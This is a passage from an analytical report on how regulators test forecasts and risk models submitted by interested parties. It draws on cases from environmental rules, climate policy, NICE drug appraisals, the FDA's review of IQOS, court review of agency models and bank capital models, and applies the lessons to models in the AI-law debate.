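One famous case tells us little about forecasts in general. Harrington and colleagues at Resources for the Future looked for every rule that had both a detailed forecast by the regulator and a later study of what happened. They asked more than fifty experts and found 25, mostly from EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), with four from California and three from abroad. They counted a forecast as accurate if the result fell within its stated range or within 25% of its central figure.

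| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The abstract gives six as the number of total cost estimates that were too low, but six is the number of estimates of cost per unit that were too low. In the journal version, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), which covers 28 rules, the estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

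These results are evidence against the theory that regulators hide the cost of their rules. In several cases, though, total cost came in low because the rule did less than the agency had promised. OSHA's consultants expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million on making coke ovens safer, but the firms spent $5 million to $7 million, in large part because they didn't fully comply. EPA's vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more per car than expected and cut emissions far less than expected. Correcting the cost forecasts without also correcting the benefit forecasts will make such rules look much better than they were.

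EPA and OSHA underestimated unit costs about as often as they overestimated them. EPA underestimated the cost of banning the pesticide aldicarb because, although it correctly predicted which substitutes potato farmers would use, it overestimated how well those would work. The spread of a plant virus may have cost the farmers over $100 million. But for rules that used prices or tradable permits and let companies choose how to comply, the agencies overestimated unit costs in seven of eight cases, and the eighth was unclear.

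Harrington and colleagues list several reasons besides new technology why agencies overestimate the cost of rules. Agencies often soften a rule late in the process without recalculating its cost. They sometimes estimate a maximum on purpose, because a court may ask whether companies can afford to comply. Companies also push agencies to correct estimates that are far too low, but nobody has the same motive to complain about estimates that are too high.

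The sample is small, and independent researchers chose which rules to study afterwards. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that economists like permit markets and may have been more eager to study them. Checks of forecasts against actual costs remain rare. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers peer-reviewed studies of the actual costs of only 13 significant EPA rules.

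The study deliberately left out industry's own forecasts but gives some examples of them. In 1994 industry expected California's low-emission cars to cost an extra $788 each, and the state regulator expected $114. The regulator's own later survey put the actual figure at $83. A 1980 review found that industry and EPA had both overestimated spending on pollution control, industry by somewhat more.

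Job forecasts can fail in the same way. In 1990 Robert Hahn and a co-author, writing for the Business Roundtable, a lobby of large companies, predicted that new limits on toxic air pollution would eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, mostly at coke ovens. Goodstein and Hodges found that by 1997 fewer than 7,000 workers had received retraining aid under the whole law, and none of them came from a closed coke plant. Aid claims miss some people who lose their jobs, but output from coke ovens and blast furnaces had risen. The report understandably left out new technology because it was too hard to predict, but this in effect assumed that there would be none.

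Readers can't correct every industry forecast by dividing it by a fixed number, because some forecasts are too low. Goodstein and Hodges found this error in forecasts for clean-up work. EPA expected sewage treatment under the 1972 Clean Water Act to cost $12.6 billion, but spending by 1981 exceeded $160 billion. Contractors and agencies both gain when such a programme grows, whereas a factory owner gains by finding a cheaper way to comply. Forecasts of the cost of complying with AI law could be wrong in either direction. Companies may automate the paperwork that the EU study estimated at 343 hours per system, but they may also find, as Colorado's officials did, that the law covers far more systems than anyone had counted.

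### The oil industry's economists

*Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) follows a group of forecasters at the consulting firm Charles River Associates, in particular the economist David Montgomery, through 25 years of American climate politics. The firm's main client in this work was the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. Benjamin Franta, then a historian at Stanford, discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in lawsuits over climate change.

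| Proposal | Forecast by Montgomery and colleagues | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions by 20% (1991) | A tax of $200 per ton of carbon; 1.7% less national income by 2020 | API |
| President Clinton's energy tax (1993) | Nearly 400,000 jobs lost by 1998 | API |
| The Kyoto climate treaty (1998) | $100 billion a year, ten times the government's estimate | API |
| The Paris climate agreement (2017) | 6.5 million jobs lost by 2040, as President Trump quoted it | American Council for Capital Formation, an anti-regulatory group |

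The reports usually named their sponsor, but people who quoted them often did not. In a 1992 letter to the New York Times, an API executive described the firm as "an economics research organization" without saying that API had paid for the study. He also misreported the study's results. Senators and representatives cited the firm in opposing a series of climate bills, and in 2013 Senator James Inhofe called it "a credible group that to my knowledge no one has challenged".

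Franta found several assumptions that raised the forecast costs. In the 1997 model, the world economy ran on labour, capital and energy, and companies cut emissions mainly by using less energy. Clean energy became available only when the carbon price reached a ceiling, and it then always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case. The economists also made an assumption common in economics, that the economy was already working as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to reduce growth. The price of clean energy is the assumption most open to criticism, because a forecast to 2030 with no technical progress repeats the mistake of the acid rain forecasts.

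The models also left out the benefits of avoiding climate change and of cleaner air. A cost model can reasonably do that, but its users presented it as a case for doing nothing. Montgomery's 1991 report addressed the benefits, but asserted with little evidence that there would be none until 2100 and that the damage would never exceed 0.5% of national income. His tax of $200 per ton of carbon equals about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide, or roughly $100 in 2020 prices. This is above the Obama administration's estimate of the harm a ton causes and below the later EPA estimate, so his conclusion depended on the size of the benefits, which he had hardly examined.

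High estimates also came from outside Charles River Associates. In 1991 the Department of Energy under the first President Bush said that the same 20% cut would need a tax of $500 a ton, two and a half times Montgomery's figure. At the time, the department was promoting an energy strategy that let emissions grow.

At a press conference in 1993, Montgomery was asked whether his study was independent and could stand peer review or was meant to satisfy his client. He said it was "certainly the first", because the economics of energy taxes was the same whoever did the calculations. In 1997 he told Congress that his Kyoto estimate was a lower bound, since the model assumed that governments would use efficient policies such as carbon taxes or trading. This was a fair point, because real climate policies are often less efficient than modeled ones. He also said that the uncertainties were "all on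 the upside", which ignored the possibility of cheaper clean energy.

His co-author Paul Bernstein gave Franta a more reflective answer in 2017. He still believed that the cost analyses were sound, and noted that groups such as MIT's climate policy programme, which also took money from fossil fuel companies, did similar work. But he thought the models were suited to comparing policies with the same climate goal, and regretted that others had used them to argue against acting at all. He believed API knew before commissioning the work that the models would show a cost.

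Franta shows who funded the forecasts, what the economists left out and how politicians used the results. He can't show how far off the forecasts were, because Congress rejected the energy tax and the later climate bills, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The full models remain proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun them with the prices that solar and wind power eventually reached to see how much of the projected $100 billion a year would remain.

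## Drug and tobacco companies' models and the bodies that check them

Drug companies in England have to hand over their models, whereas outsiders never got to rerun the ones the oil industry paid for. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for, usually starting from a model that the manufacturer builds and submits. Because the manufacturer stands to gain the most from a favourable result, NICE has academics examine the model closely before it decides.

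### The price of a healthy year

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year with symptoms that halve a patient's quality of life counts as 0.5, so a drug can earn QALYs by lengthening life or by making it better. NICE compares the new drug with the treatment patients already get and divides the extra cost by the extra health:

cost per QALY = (cost with the new drug − cost with current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with the new drug − QALYs with current treatment)

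The decision-making committees compare this ratio with a range. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a drug's ratio should fall below the range for the drug to be recommended for routine use. If the ratio is within the range, the committee also considers how uncertain the estimate is and how innovative the drug is. A drug with a ratio above the range is not considered cost-effective.

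NICE's standard cost-effectiveness threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year until April 2026 and is now £25,000 to £35,000. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE can go as high as £300,000.

Ministers chose the new range, the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999, as Britain struck a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE defended this by saying that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. That is reasonable, but it makes the threshold a political choice. The practical effect may be small, because NICE already recommends 91% of the roughly 70 medicines it evaluates each year and expects the higher range to add three to five.

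### Half a year or a year and a half

Suppose a new cancer drug costs £30,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and cuts the share of patients who die each year from 39% to 25%. The company's trial follows patients for a little over three years, and by the end 40% of those on the new drug are alive, compared with 20% of those on the existing treatment. To keep the arithmetic simple, every year of life counts as a full QALY and there is no discounting.

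During the trial, patients on the new drug lived 0.5 years longer on average, which works out at £60,000 per QALY, far above the range. But this calculation treats every survivor as if they died the day the trial ended, and the new drug has twice as many survivors. Someone therefore has to estimate what happens to survivors after the trial.

The company fits a curve to the trial data and extends it, which assumes that the drug keeps working for life. This gives a gain of 1.5 years, at a cost of £20,000 per QALY. A sceptic might assume that the drug stops working when the trial ends and that the survivors die at the same rate as everyone else from then on. The gain is then 0.9 years, at a cost of £33,000 per QALY.

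| What the modeller assumes | Years gained | Cost per QALY | Highest extra cost that meets £25,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the trial counts | 0.5 | £60,000 | £12,500 |
| The drug stops working when the trial ends | 0.9 | £33,000 | £22,500 |
| The drug works for life | 1.5 | £20,000 | £37,500 |

The trial data can't show which of the last two rows is right, because the rows differ only in what happens after the trial ended. The choice between them is worth £15,000 a patient to the company. Smaller assumptions matter too. If a year with this cancer counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, every cost per QALY in the table rises by a quarter, which takes the sceptic's estimate to about £42,000, above the top of the range.

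### Reviewers, replacement assumptions and discounts

NICE requires the company to submit its model as a working file. An external assessment group, a university team under contract to NICE, then checks the formulas, reruns the model and corrects any errors. It replaces the assumptions it finds hard to defend, such as a treatment benefit that lasts for life, and reports its own preferred estimate alongside the company's. A committee that includes doctors, economists and lay members decides which assumptions to accept.

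A company that gets an unwelcome answer can send more evidence or cut its price. If the committee in the example accepted the sceptic's assumption, a £7,500 discount would bring the drug down to £25,000 per QALY without the company having to concede that its own curve was wrong. This makes agreement much easier. But these discounts are usually confidential, so outsiders often can't work out what ratio the committee finally accepted.

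Sometimes the two sides postpone the argument while the NHS pays for the drug for a limited period and the company keeps following its patients. NICE then looks again with several more years of data. In the example, two more years would probably be enough to distinguish the second row from the third. This amounts to validation, which hardly any models in the debate over AI law have had.

Reviewers usually work with the company's model structure because they don't have time to build a new one, and replacing a parameter is easier than noticing a missing step.

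### The company that wanted NICE's model

The NHS is an interested party too, because a high cost per QALY is a reason to refuse a drug or demand a discount. In the 2000s NICE used a cost-effectiveness model to restrict three Alzheimer's drugs, including Aricept, which Eisai sold together with Pfizer. NICE gave the companies a read-only copy of the model, which they couldn't run with their own inputs.

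Eisai took NICE to court in 2007, the first such challenge NICE had faced, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. The High Court found for NICE on five of six claims, according to BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008). Eisai won on discrimination law but lost on whether the consultation had been fair, so it appealed that point.

The Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai in 2008. The judges acknowledged that NICE had been remarkably open about the rest of the process, but thought this made its refusal to release a working copy of the model stand out. Without one, companies were at "a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model". LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* draws the wider principle from the case that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh what fairness requires.

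The court gave NICE 14 days from the end of the appeal period to release the working model, and gave the companies 42 days to respond. The House of Lords refused to hear NICE's appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models to the parties it consults when they ask, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

Even with this rule, a company may well run the model hundreds of times and publish only the runs that help it. But NICE's academics have the same file, so they can repeat the company's run and then change one more number.

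The judges ruled on the procedure and did not decide whether the model was right. NICE extended its recommendation of the drugs to people with mild Alzheimer's disease in 2011, after a new appraisal.

### Do sponsors get better answers?

Most published studies of cost per QALY never go through a review like NICE's. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, took 8,192 cost-per-QALY studies from a Tufts University registry, covering 1976 to 2021. Drug, device and biotechnology companies had paid for 30% of them.

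| Result | Industry-sponsored | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Below $50,000 per QALY | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| Above $150,000 per QALY, or less effective and more expensive than the alternative | 7.3% | 19.2% |

After adjusting for the disease, the type of study and its quality score, Xie and Zhou found that industry-sponsored studies had about twice the odds of reporting a result below $50,000. An increase from 65.4% to 78.1% nearly doubles the odds, from about 1.9 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1, but raises the probability by only about a fifth, so "twice the odds" does not mean "twice as likely" here.

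Among studies of treatments that worked better and cost more, those with industry sponsors reported a cost per QALY 33% lower than other studies did, with a margin of error from 26% to 40%. A 33% reduction would take a drug from £37,000 per QALY, above NICE's range, to £25,000, at the bottom of it.

An earlier review in the same journal, by Bell and colleagues (2006), found much the same in 494 studies published up to 2001. Industry-sponsored studies had about three times the odds of reporting a cost-effectiveness ratio below $50,000 per QALY.

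Neither review shows that anybody cheated. Companies drop drugs that look like poor value and pay for studies of the better ones. They also set prices knowing the threshold, so a ratio just below it may be accurate because the company chose a price that would produce it. Academics may prefer to study expensive treatments that are already in dispute. Some unfavourable studies are never published, and Xie and Zhou think this selective publication has become worse among industry-sponsored work. They couldn't check whether each study compared the drug with a sensible alternative.

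Xie and Zhou found the gap in studies that used a model to combine several sources and project years ahead, but found no significant gap in studies that calculated cost per QALY directly from the patients in a trial. This counts against the idea that companies simply sponsor better drugs, which should produce a gap in both kinds of study. Companies have much more freedom in a model, since they choose the sources and the curve that extends beyond the data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the trial-based studies were a minority and a real gap is harder to detect in a smaller group.

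A larger share of the industry-sponsored studies had high quality scores, and the gap persisted among studies that scored above 3 on the registry's scale of 0 to 7. A high score therefore doesn't rule out inputs that are all biased in the same direction.

Xie and Zhou want health systems to use analyses by independent bodies, especially in poorer countries that set prices from published studies because they can't afford their own reviewers.

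### Philip Morris International's forecast of lives saved

American tobacco law requires a different kind of forecast from a company that wants to advertise a product as less dangerous than cigarettes. The company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that doing so would benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. A product that is safer for every smoker who switches can still fail this test if it attracts teenagers or people who would otherwise have quit tobacco.

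In 2016 Philip Morris International applied to market IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. Americans couldn't buy IQOS yet, so the company had no data on how they would use it and built a risk model. *Modeling the Population Health Impact of Introducing a Modified Risk Tobacco Product* (Djurdjevic, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model works. Lee was an outside consultant, and the others worked for the company.

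The model follows 10,000 simulated men and 10,000 simulated women from 1990 to 2010, once without IQOS on the market and once with it. Each year everyone has some chance of starting, quitting or switching. A parameter called *f* gives the exposure of someone who uses only IQOS as a fraction of a smoker's exposure, and the company used values from 0.1 to 0.3, based on chemical tests and biological measurements. The model sets the exposure of people who both smoke and use IQOS halfway between that of smokers and that of people who use only IQOS. Risk falls gradually after a switch. If *f* is 0.2 and the extra risk of a disease halves every ten years after quitting, a smoker who switches still has 60% of a continuing smoker's extra risk after ten years and 40% after twenty.

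In the company's main scenario, 17% of smokers use IQOS within ten years, made up of 15% who have given up cigarettes completely and 2% who use both. The model compares deaths from lung cancer, heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease over twenty years.

| Exposure from IQOS, as a share of a smoker's (*f*) | Fewer deaths over 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,235 |
| 0.1 | 90,156 |
| 0.3 | 70,275 |

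If all smoking had stopped in 1990, the model would have shown 935,000 fewer deaths.

Each 0.1 increase in *f* reduces the number of lives saved by about 10,000. If this trend stays linear, the benefit disappears only when *f* is close to 1, meaning IQOS is about as dangerous as a cigarette. This is because hardly anyone in the scenario takes up IQOS who wouldn't otherwise have smoked, and few people use it instead of quitting. Under these assumptions, any product safer than a cigarette saves lives, and the research on toxic chemicals affects only how many.

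### The critics and the company's answer

Max, Sung and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco reviewed the company's model in *Modelling the impact of a new tobacco product* (2018), funded by the National Institutes of Health and the FDA. Their best objections were to its assumptions about behaviour. The company expected few young people to use IQOS because the device was expensive, but tobacco companies hand out coupons and teenagers share devices. The company also assumed that few people would use both IQOS and cigarettes, although its own research in Japan had found that 36% of IQOS users also used another tobacco product.

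They also asked why the model started in 1990, when more Americans smoked and so more could benefit from switching. The baseline raises that number further, because smoking stayed roughly level for twenty years in the company's simulated world without IQOS, while in reality it fell.

Max and colleagues also objected that the model covered only four diseases and used low estimates of how deadly smoking is. These choices would understate the benefit of IQOS, not exaggerate it as they concluded, because switching to something safer saves more lives if cigarettes kill more people than the model assumes. The company had made this point in a passage that the critics quote, estimating that counting every disease would raise the number of deaths avoided by about half.

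When the FDA asked in November 2017 to see how the model worked, Philip Morris International supplied its code and more information about the inputs within a month, according to Popova, Max and colleagues (2018) in *PMI’s December 22, 2017 amendment to its IQOS MRTP application*. They called the details helpful but said the company still hadn't dealt with their objections.

The FDA had also found two very different figures for Japan. The company's panel of IQOS buyers suggested that 65% had switched completely, while the agency's analysis of another company study found that 85% of users were still smoking. The company replied that the studies were too different to compare. Popova and colleagues pointed out that the panel included only buyers who had registered their IQOS, who are probably the product's keenest users.

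The company's main defence was that it kept finding a benefit even when it varied its assumptions widely. It told the FDA that the inputs showing no benefit were very implausible. Lee, Abrams and colleagues (2020) gave this some support in *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products*, which compared thirteen models of safer tobacco products, six with tobacco company funding and seven with public funding. They reported that most of the modellers expected a benefit. Several of the researchers worked for tobacco companies, and others were university academics. The researchers conceded that twenty years is too short to show harm to young people who start with the new product and move on to cigarettes.

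Max and colleagues examined four models of e-cigarettes and found that two showed a benefit and two showed harm. All four treated e-cigarettes as safer than cigarettes, but they differed in their estimates of how many people would start or quit smoking because of e-cigarettes. Estimates of this kind were also the weakest part of the Philip Morris model.

### What the FDA decided

In July 2020 the FDA refused to let the company claim that IQOS reduces the risk of disease. It did allow the company to say that switching completely reduces the body's exposure to harmful chemicals, a claim that has to meet a lower legal standard. FDA reviewers relied on laboratory and clinical evidence for both decisions and gave the model little weight. They wrote that the company had offered no evidence for its forecast that 17% of smokers would use IQOS after ten years and 30% after twenty. They couldn't tell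 whether the forecast depended on the advertising claim, and they cited e-cigarettes as proof that nobody can reliably predict who will take up a new tobacco product.

Max, Lempert and colleagues repeated the criticism in *PMPSA's Population Health Impact Model for IQOS underestimates the health impact* (2021), when the company sought approval for a newer version of the device. The FDA approved the device in March 2022.

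The 17% forecast was never fairly tested, because a patent dispute kept IQOS off the American market from November 2021 to March 2025. But the company surveyed 439 established American users, and FDA's *Technical Project Lead Review of MRTPA(s)* (2026) reports that 48.8% of them still smoked cigarettes. The figure in the company's scenario was two in seventeen, or about 12%. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's figure covers only people who use a substantial amount of both products, and the typical user in the survey had been using IQOS for less than a year and might still have been switching. The survey also drew on the company's own database of users, who may be unusually committed.

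Under the model's own assumptions, this mistake matters less than it seems. If *f* is 0.2, people who switch completely avoid 80% of a smoker's exposure, and people who use both products avoid 40%. The average is 75% with the company's mix of users and 60% with the survey's, so the benefit falls by only a fifth. But if people who use both products gain nothing, the survey's average drops to 41%, nearly half below the company's 75%. The important assumption is therefore that people who use both get half the benefit of switching completely. Max and colleagues questioned it in 2018, citing evidence that people who use both cigarettes and e-cigarettes may be worse off than those who only smoke. The FDA also doubted that harm rises in a straight line with exposure.

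When the company applied to renew its permission, it submitted a revised model. The new version covered 2010 to 2080, assumed that IQOS arrived in 2024, and estimated 15,519 fewer deaths. That was less than a quarter of the lower figure in the original forecast, which covered a much shorter period. The FDA's reviewers called the new model uninformative and said the company had not clearly described or justified key parts of it. In April 2026 they recommended renewal anyway, citing the evidence on toxic chemicals and the survey, in which about half of the users had stopped smoking.

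### More evidence for models that carry more weight

The FDA now has a general procedure for deciding how far to trust a drug company's model, published in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). Regulators and drug companies wrote it together through an international council, and European regulators gave it final approval in January, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026).

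Under M15, the company first states the question that the model should help to answer. It then rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Influence is how much weight the model's results carry next to the other evidence, and is generally high if the model is the only evidence. The consequence depends on how badly patients could suffer and how likely that is. Together, the two ratings give the "model risk", the danger that the model contributes to a harmful decision.

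Suppose a company has tested a drug that patients take twice a day and wants approval for a once-a-day tablet. It simulates the level of the drug in patients' blood. The simulation has little influence if the company has also run a trial of the new tablet, and high influence if it is the only evidence for the new tablet. A mistake about a hay fever drug would cause some sneezing, but with a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney, patients could lose the kidney, so the FDA would expect much stronger evidence that the simulation is right.

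Even a low-risk model has to meet the accepted standards for its type. The company should check its code for errors, justify the data it left out, and include a sensitivity analysis. Higher-risk models require more work. Under the guidance, validation against independent data is always welcome and sometimes essential. The FDA also recommends that, before looking at the data, companies write down the analysis and the tests the model must pass, and that they report any later changes. They should submit their data and code, or have them ready for reviewers.

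The guidance isn't legally binding, and the company rates its own model. A rating of "medium" is as vague as "low" in an AI developer's risk report, but the drug company, unlike the AI developer, has to defend its rating to a regulator who can see the code and refuse to approve the drug.

M15 doesn't cover tobacco, but its logic fits how the FDA reviewed IQOS. The model was the company's main evidence for the size of the effect on the whole population, and a mistake could have affected millions of people. Nobody had independent data on American users to test the model against. Since the reviewers couldn't make the model more reliable, they gave it less weight and made the company's case depend on the other evidence.

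## What lets a regulator check a risk model

The FDA had the code for Philip Morris International's model and still gave the model little weight, so a regulator needs more than a working copy of a model to check it properly. The disputes over AI law, carbon, medicines and tobacco suggest seven conditions for a proper check.

### Seven conditions

With an executable model, a regulator's staff can change one number and see how much the result changes. Eisai won access to NICE's executable model in court, but the oil industry's climate cost models remain closed. Regulators don't need the file for a very simple model, such as the one behind the €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act, because anyone with a calculator can rebuild it.

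Readers also need to be able to trace each input. DIGITALEUROPE named its source, which made its mistake about the €3.3 billion figure easy to find. Tracing the US Chamber of Commerce's 1% productivity loss leads to Longe's unsupported assumption about Florida.

The modeller should state the baseline, and someone should check whether it could be true. Wagener's preemption estimate and California's cybercrime forecast both failed that check.

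A sensitivity analysis should vary the inputs together, across their plausible ranges. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, expected deaths rise most when laboratory success and people's willingness to try increase together, so an analyst who changed one input at a time would miss the largest increase.

A risk model is easier to check when several people have modeled the same question. A regulator can see how much results can depend on the choice of economic model only by comparing the Chamber's study with the James Madison Institute's.

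Reviewers need access and time. California's Department of Finance noticed odd results in the privacy agency's assessment but didn't trace them to the growth rates. METR needed weeks of privileged access to study Anthropic's pace of research.

The last condition is that the model makes a prediction someone can later compare with what happened, as economists did with forecasts of the acid rain programme's cost.

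| Model | Can outsiders rerun it? | Source for the decisive input | Stated baseline | Inputs varied together | Rival estimate | Reviewer with access | Prediction to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compliance costs (Renda and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Preemption gains (Wagener) | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado jobs (Young and colleagues) | With a REMI licence | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
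| California privacy rules (Behnke and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | Yes, but wrong | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 97 million jobs (Sanders's staff) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI-enabled cyberattack (SaferAI) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Bioterrorism (Righetti) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
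| August risk report (Anthropic) | No | Hidden | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |

The input that most affects a model's result is the hardest for a regulator to check. For Renda and colleagues, that input is the 10% of systems that count as high-risk. For Righetti, it is how many more people would try an attack. Anyone can rerun Carlsmith's six-step calculation in a minute, but all six probabilities are his own judgments. Anthropic's report was reviewed by METR, which was unusually well placed to do so, but it contains no calculation that an outsider could rerun.

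### Auditing the modeller as well as the model

Even a good sensitivity analysis only explores the ranges that the modeller chose. The standard example is the safety model for the nuclear waste repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which joined 286 smaller models. One key input was how fast water seeps down through the rock, which the modellers put at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the repository, so rainwater must have got there within decades. The revised rate was about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks, and testing values within their original range would not have revealed that.

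Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, retell this case to argue for what they call sensitivity auditing. The title comes from a character in an Italian novel whose priest tries to confuse him with Latin, and they think that people often use mathematics in the same way. An auditor examines the whole process of modelling, including who wanted the answer and what the modellers left out. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, give the current checklist:

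1. Check whether the mathematics is there to impress.
2. Hunt for assumptions, especially unstated ones.
3. Look for uncertainty that someone has shrunk or inflated to suit the conclusion.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does.
5. Make the model transparent.
6. Ask whether it answers the right question, and whose losses it ignores.
7. Do a thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

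A Dutch case shows what looking for assumptions involves. In 2000 the Dutch health council reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The government asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal, and the institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 a year, out of about 110. Other researchers later identified 35 assumptions in the calculation. In a workshop that included experts from the institute, they ranked the assumptions by their likely effect on the answer and scored the evidence for each. The assumptions that mattered most tended to have the weakest evidence, and the highest-ranked was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. Many of the worst problems were in input numbers the institute had taken from other fields.

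A geometric argument supports the seventh rule. If the range of each input is one side of a box, an analyst who starts in the middle and changes one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside. With three inputs the ball fills 52% of the box, but with ten it fills only 0.25%, so nearly every combination goes untested. Saltelli and colleagues borrow a comparison with scaffolding, which can't be tested properly by shaking one ladder at a time.

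The checklist catches problems in the AI models that a technical review could miss. The Sanders staff's count of lost fast-food jobs fails the third rule because it is precise to a single job. California's assessment would fail the sixth rule even if every growth rate were corrected, because it assigned no value to protection from unfair automated decisions.

Critics who ask who paid for a model may stop there. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and agencies ask modellers to disclose their funding together with the model's purpose, what it excludes and how sensitive it is. Alongside these other disclosures, the funding information helps a reviewer decide where to look first. The checklist doesn't define what counts as passing, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether an omission is fatal. Partly for that reason, Saltelli and colleagues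 want people affected by the decision to take part in the audit.

### What American courts ask of an agency

A federal agency that bases a rule on a model may have to defend it in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, judges can strike down a rule as arbitrary. They usually defer to the agency on technical points and don't redo the modelling, but they expect the agency to disclose and explain the model and apply it to a situation it fits.

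*Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007) was about disclosure. The regulator had raised truck drivers' daily driving limit from ten hours to eleven, relying partly on a model of how fatigue causes crashes. It had changed the model's method without giving the public a chance to comment and had not explained some critical steps, so the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the longer limit. By the end of 2008 the regulator had put its reasoning on the record, where critics could challenge it, and had restored the eleven-hour limit they opposed.

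The same court had set out the duty to explain in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a case about lead in petrol. An agency may rely on a predictive model if it explains the assumptions and the method, and it must give a full analytical defence if somebody challenges them. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), EPA had assessed a chemical used in polyurethane foam with a general model of how gases spread through the air, although the chemical is a solid at ordinary temperatures. The judges found no rational relationship between the model and the way the chemical behaves. They accept that models simplify, so they object to a poor fit only when the mismatch matters.

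EPA's 2009 guidance on environmental models goes further than the courts. It recommends peer review, comparison with real data, and making models available to the public for free. In a passage that Saltelli and colleagues quote, it also recommends that a sensitivity analysis measure the effect of each input while all the others vary. But the guidance is advisory, so an agency can depart from it.

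In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that requires agencies to be open about uncertainty and to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code where applicable. On paper this is close to the conditions above. The order also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent, which could cause problems for anyone modelling a rare catastrophe. It leaves alleged violations to an official chosen by the head of the agency, and many scientists warned that political appointees would decide which science counts. Their concern is reasonable, since the same administration did not seek peer review when it changed how EPA values clean air.

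Court review covers agencies, but most of the American models in the AI debate went to legislators. Congress could have cited Wagener's $600 billion figure in passing preemption, and no judge would have asked him to explain his baseline.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

Bank regulators have already tried letting banks measure their own risk under supervision. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans need more capital. If the rule requires capital equal to 8% of a loan multiplied by its risk weight, a €100 million loan needs €4 million of capital at a risk weight of 50% and €2 million at 25%.

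The international Basel II rules, agreed in 2004, have allowed large banks to estimate much of this risk with their own models once a supervisor approves them. Capital is expensive, so every bank gains from a low estimate.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) used records of individual loans in Germany, where banks switched to their own risk models at different times. The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than other loans, despite having lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and priced it correctly when their own money was at stake.

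Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's chance of default, using large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's capital ratio by as much as a third.

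Firms sometimes change a risk model when its results become inconvenient. In January 2012, an office of JPMorgan Chase was exceeding its risk limit when it adopted a new model. The new model cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million, but one of its spreadsheets mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The office later lost about $6 billion.

Banks sometimes overstate their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, compared the daily trading losses of Canada's largest banks with the loss thresholds the banks had estimated. If the estimates had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them on 74 of the 7,354 days, but they did so on two. The banks were therefore holding more capital than they needed. Banks have an incentive to report low risk, but caution, concern for their reputation and supervision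 can outweigh it.

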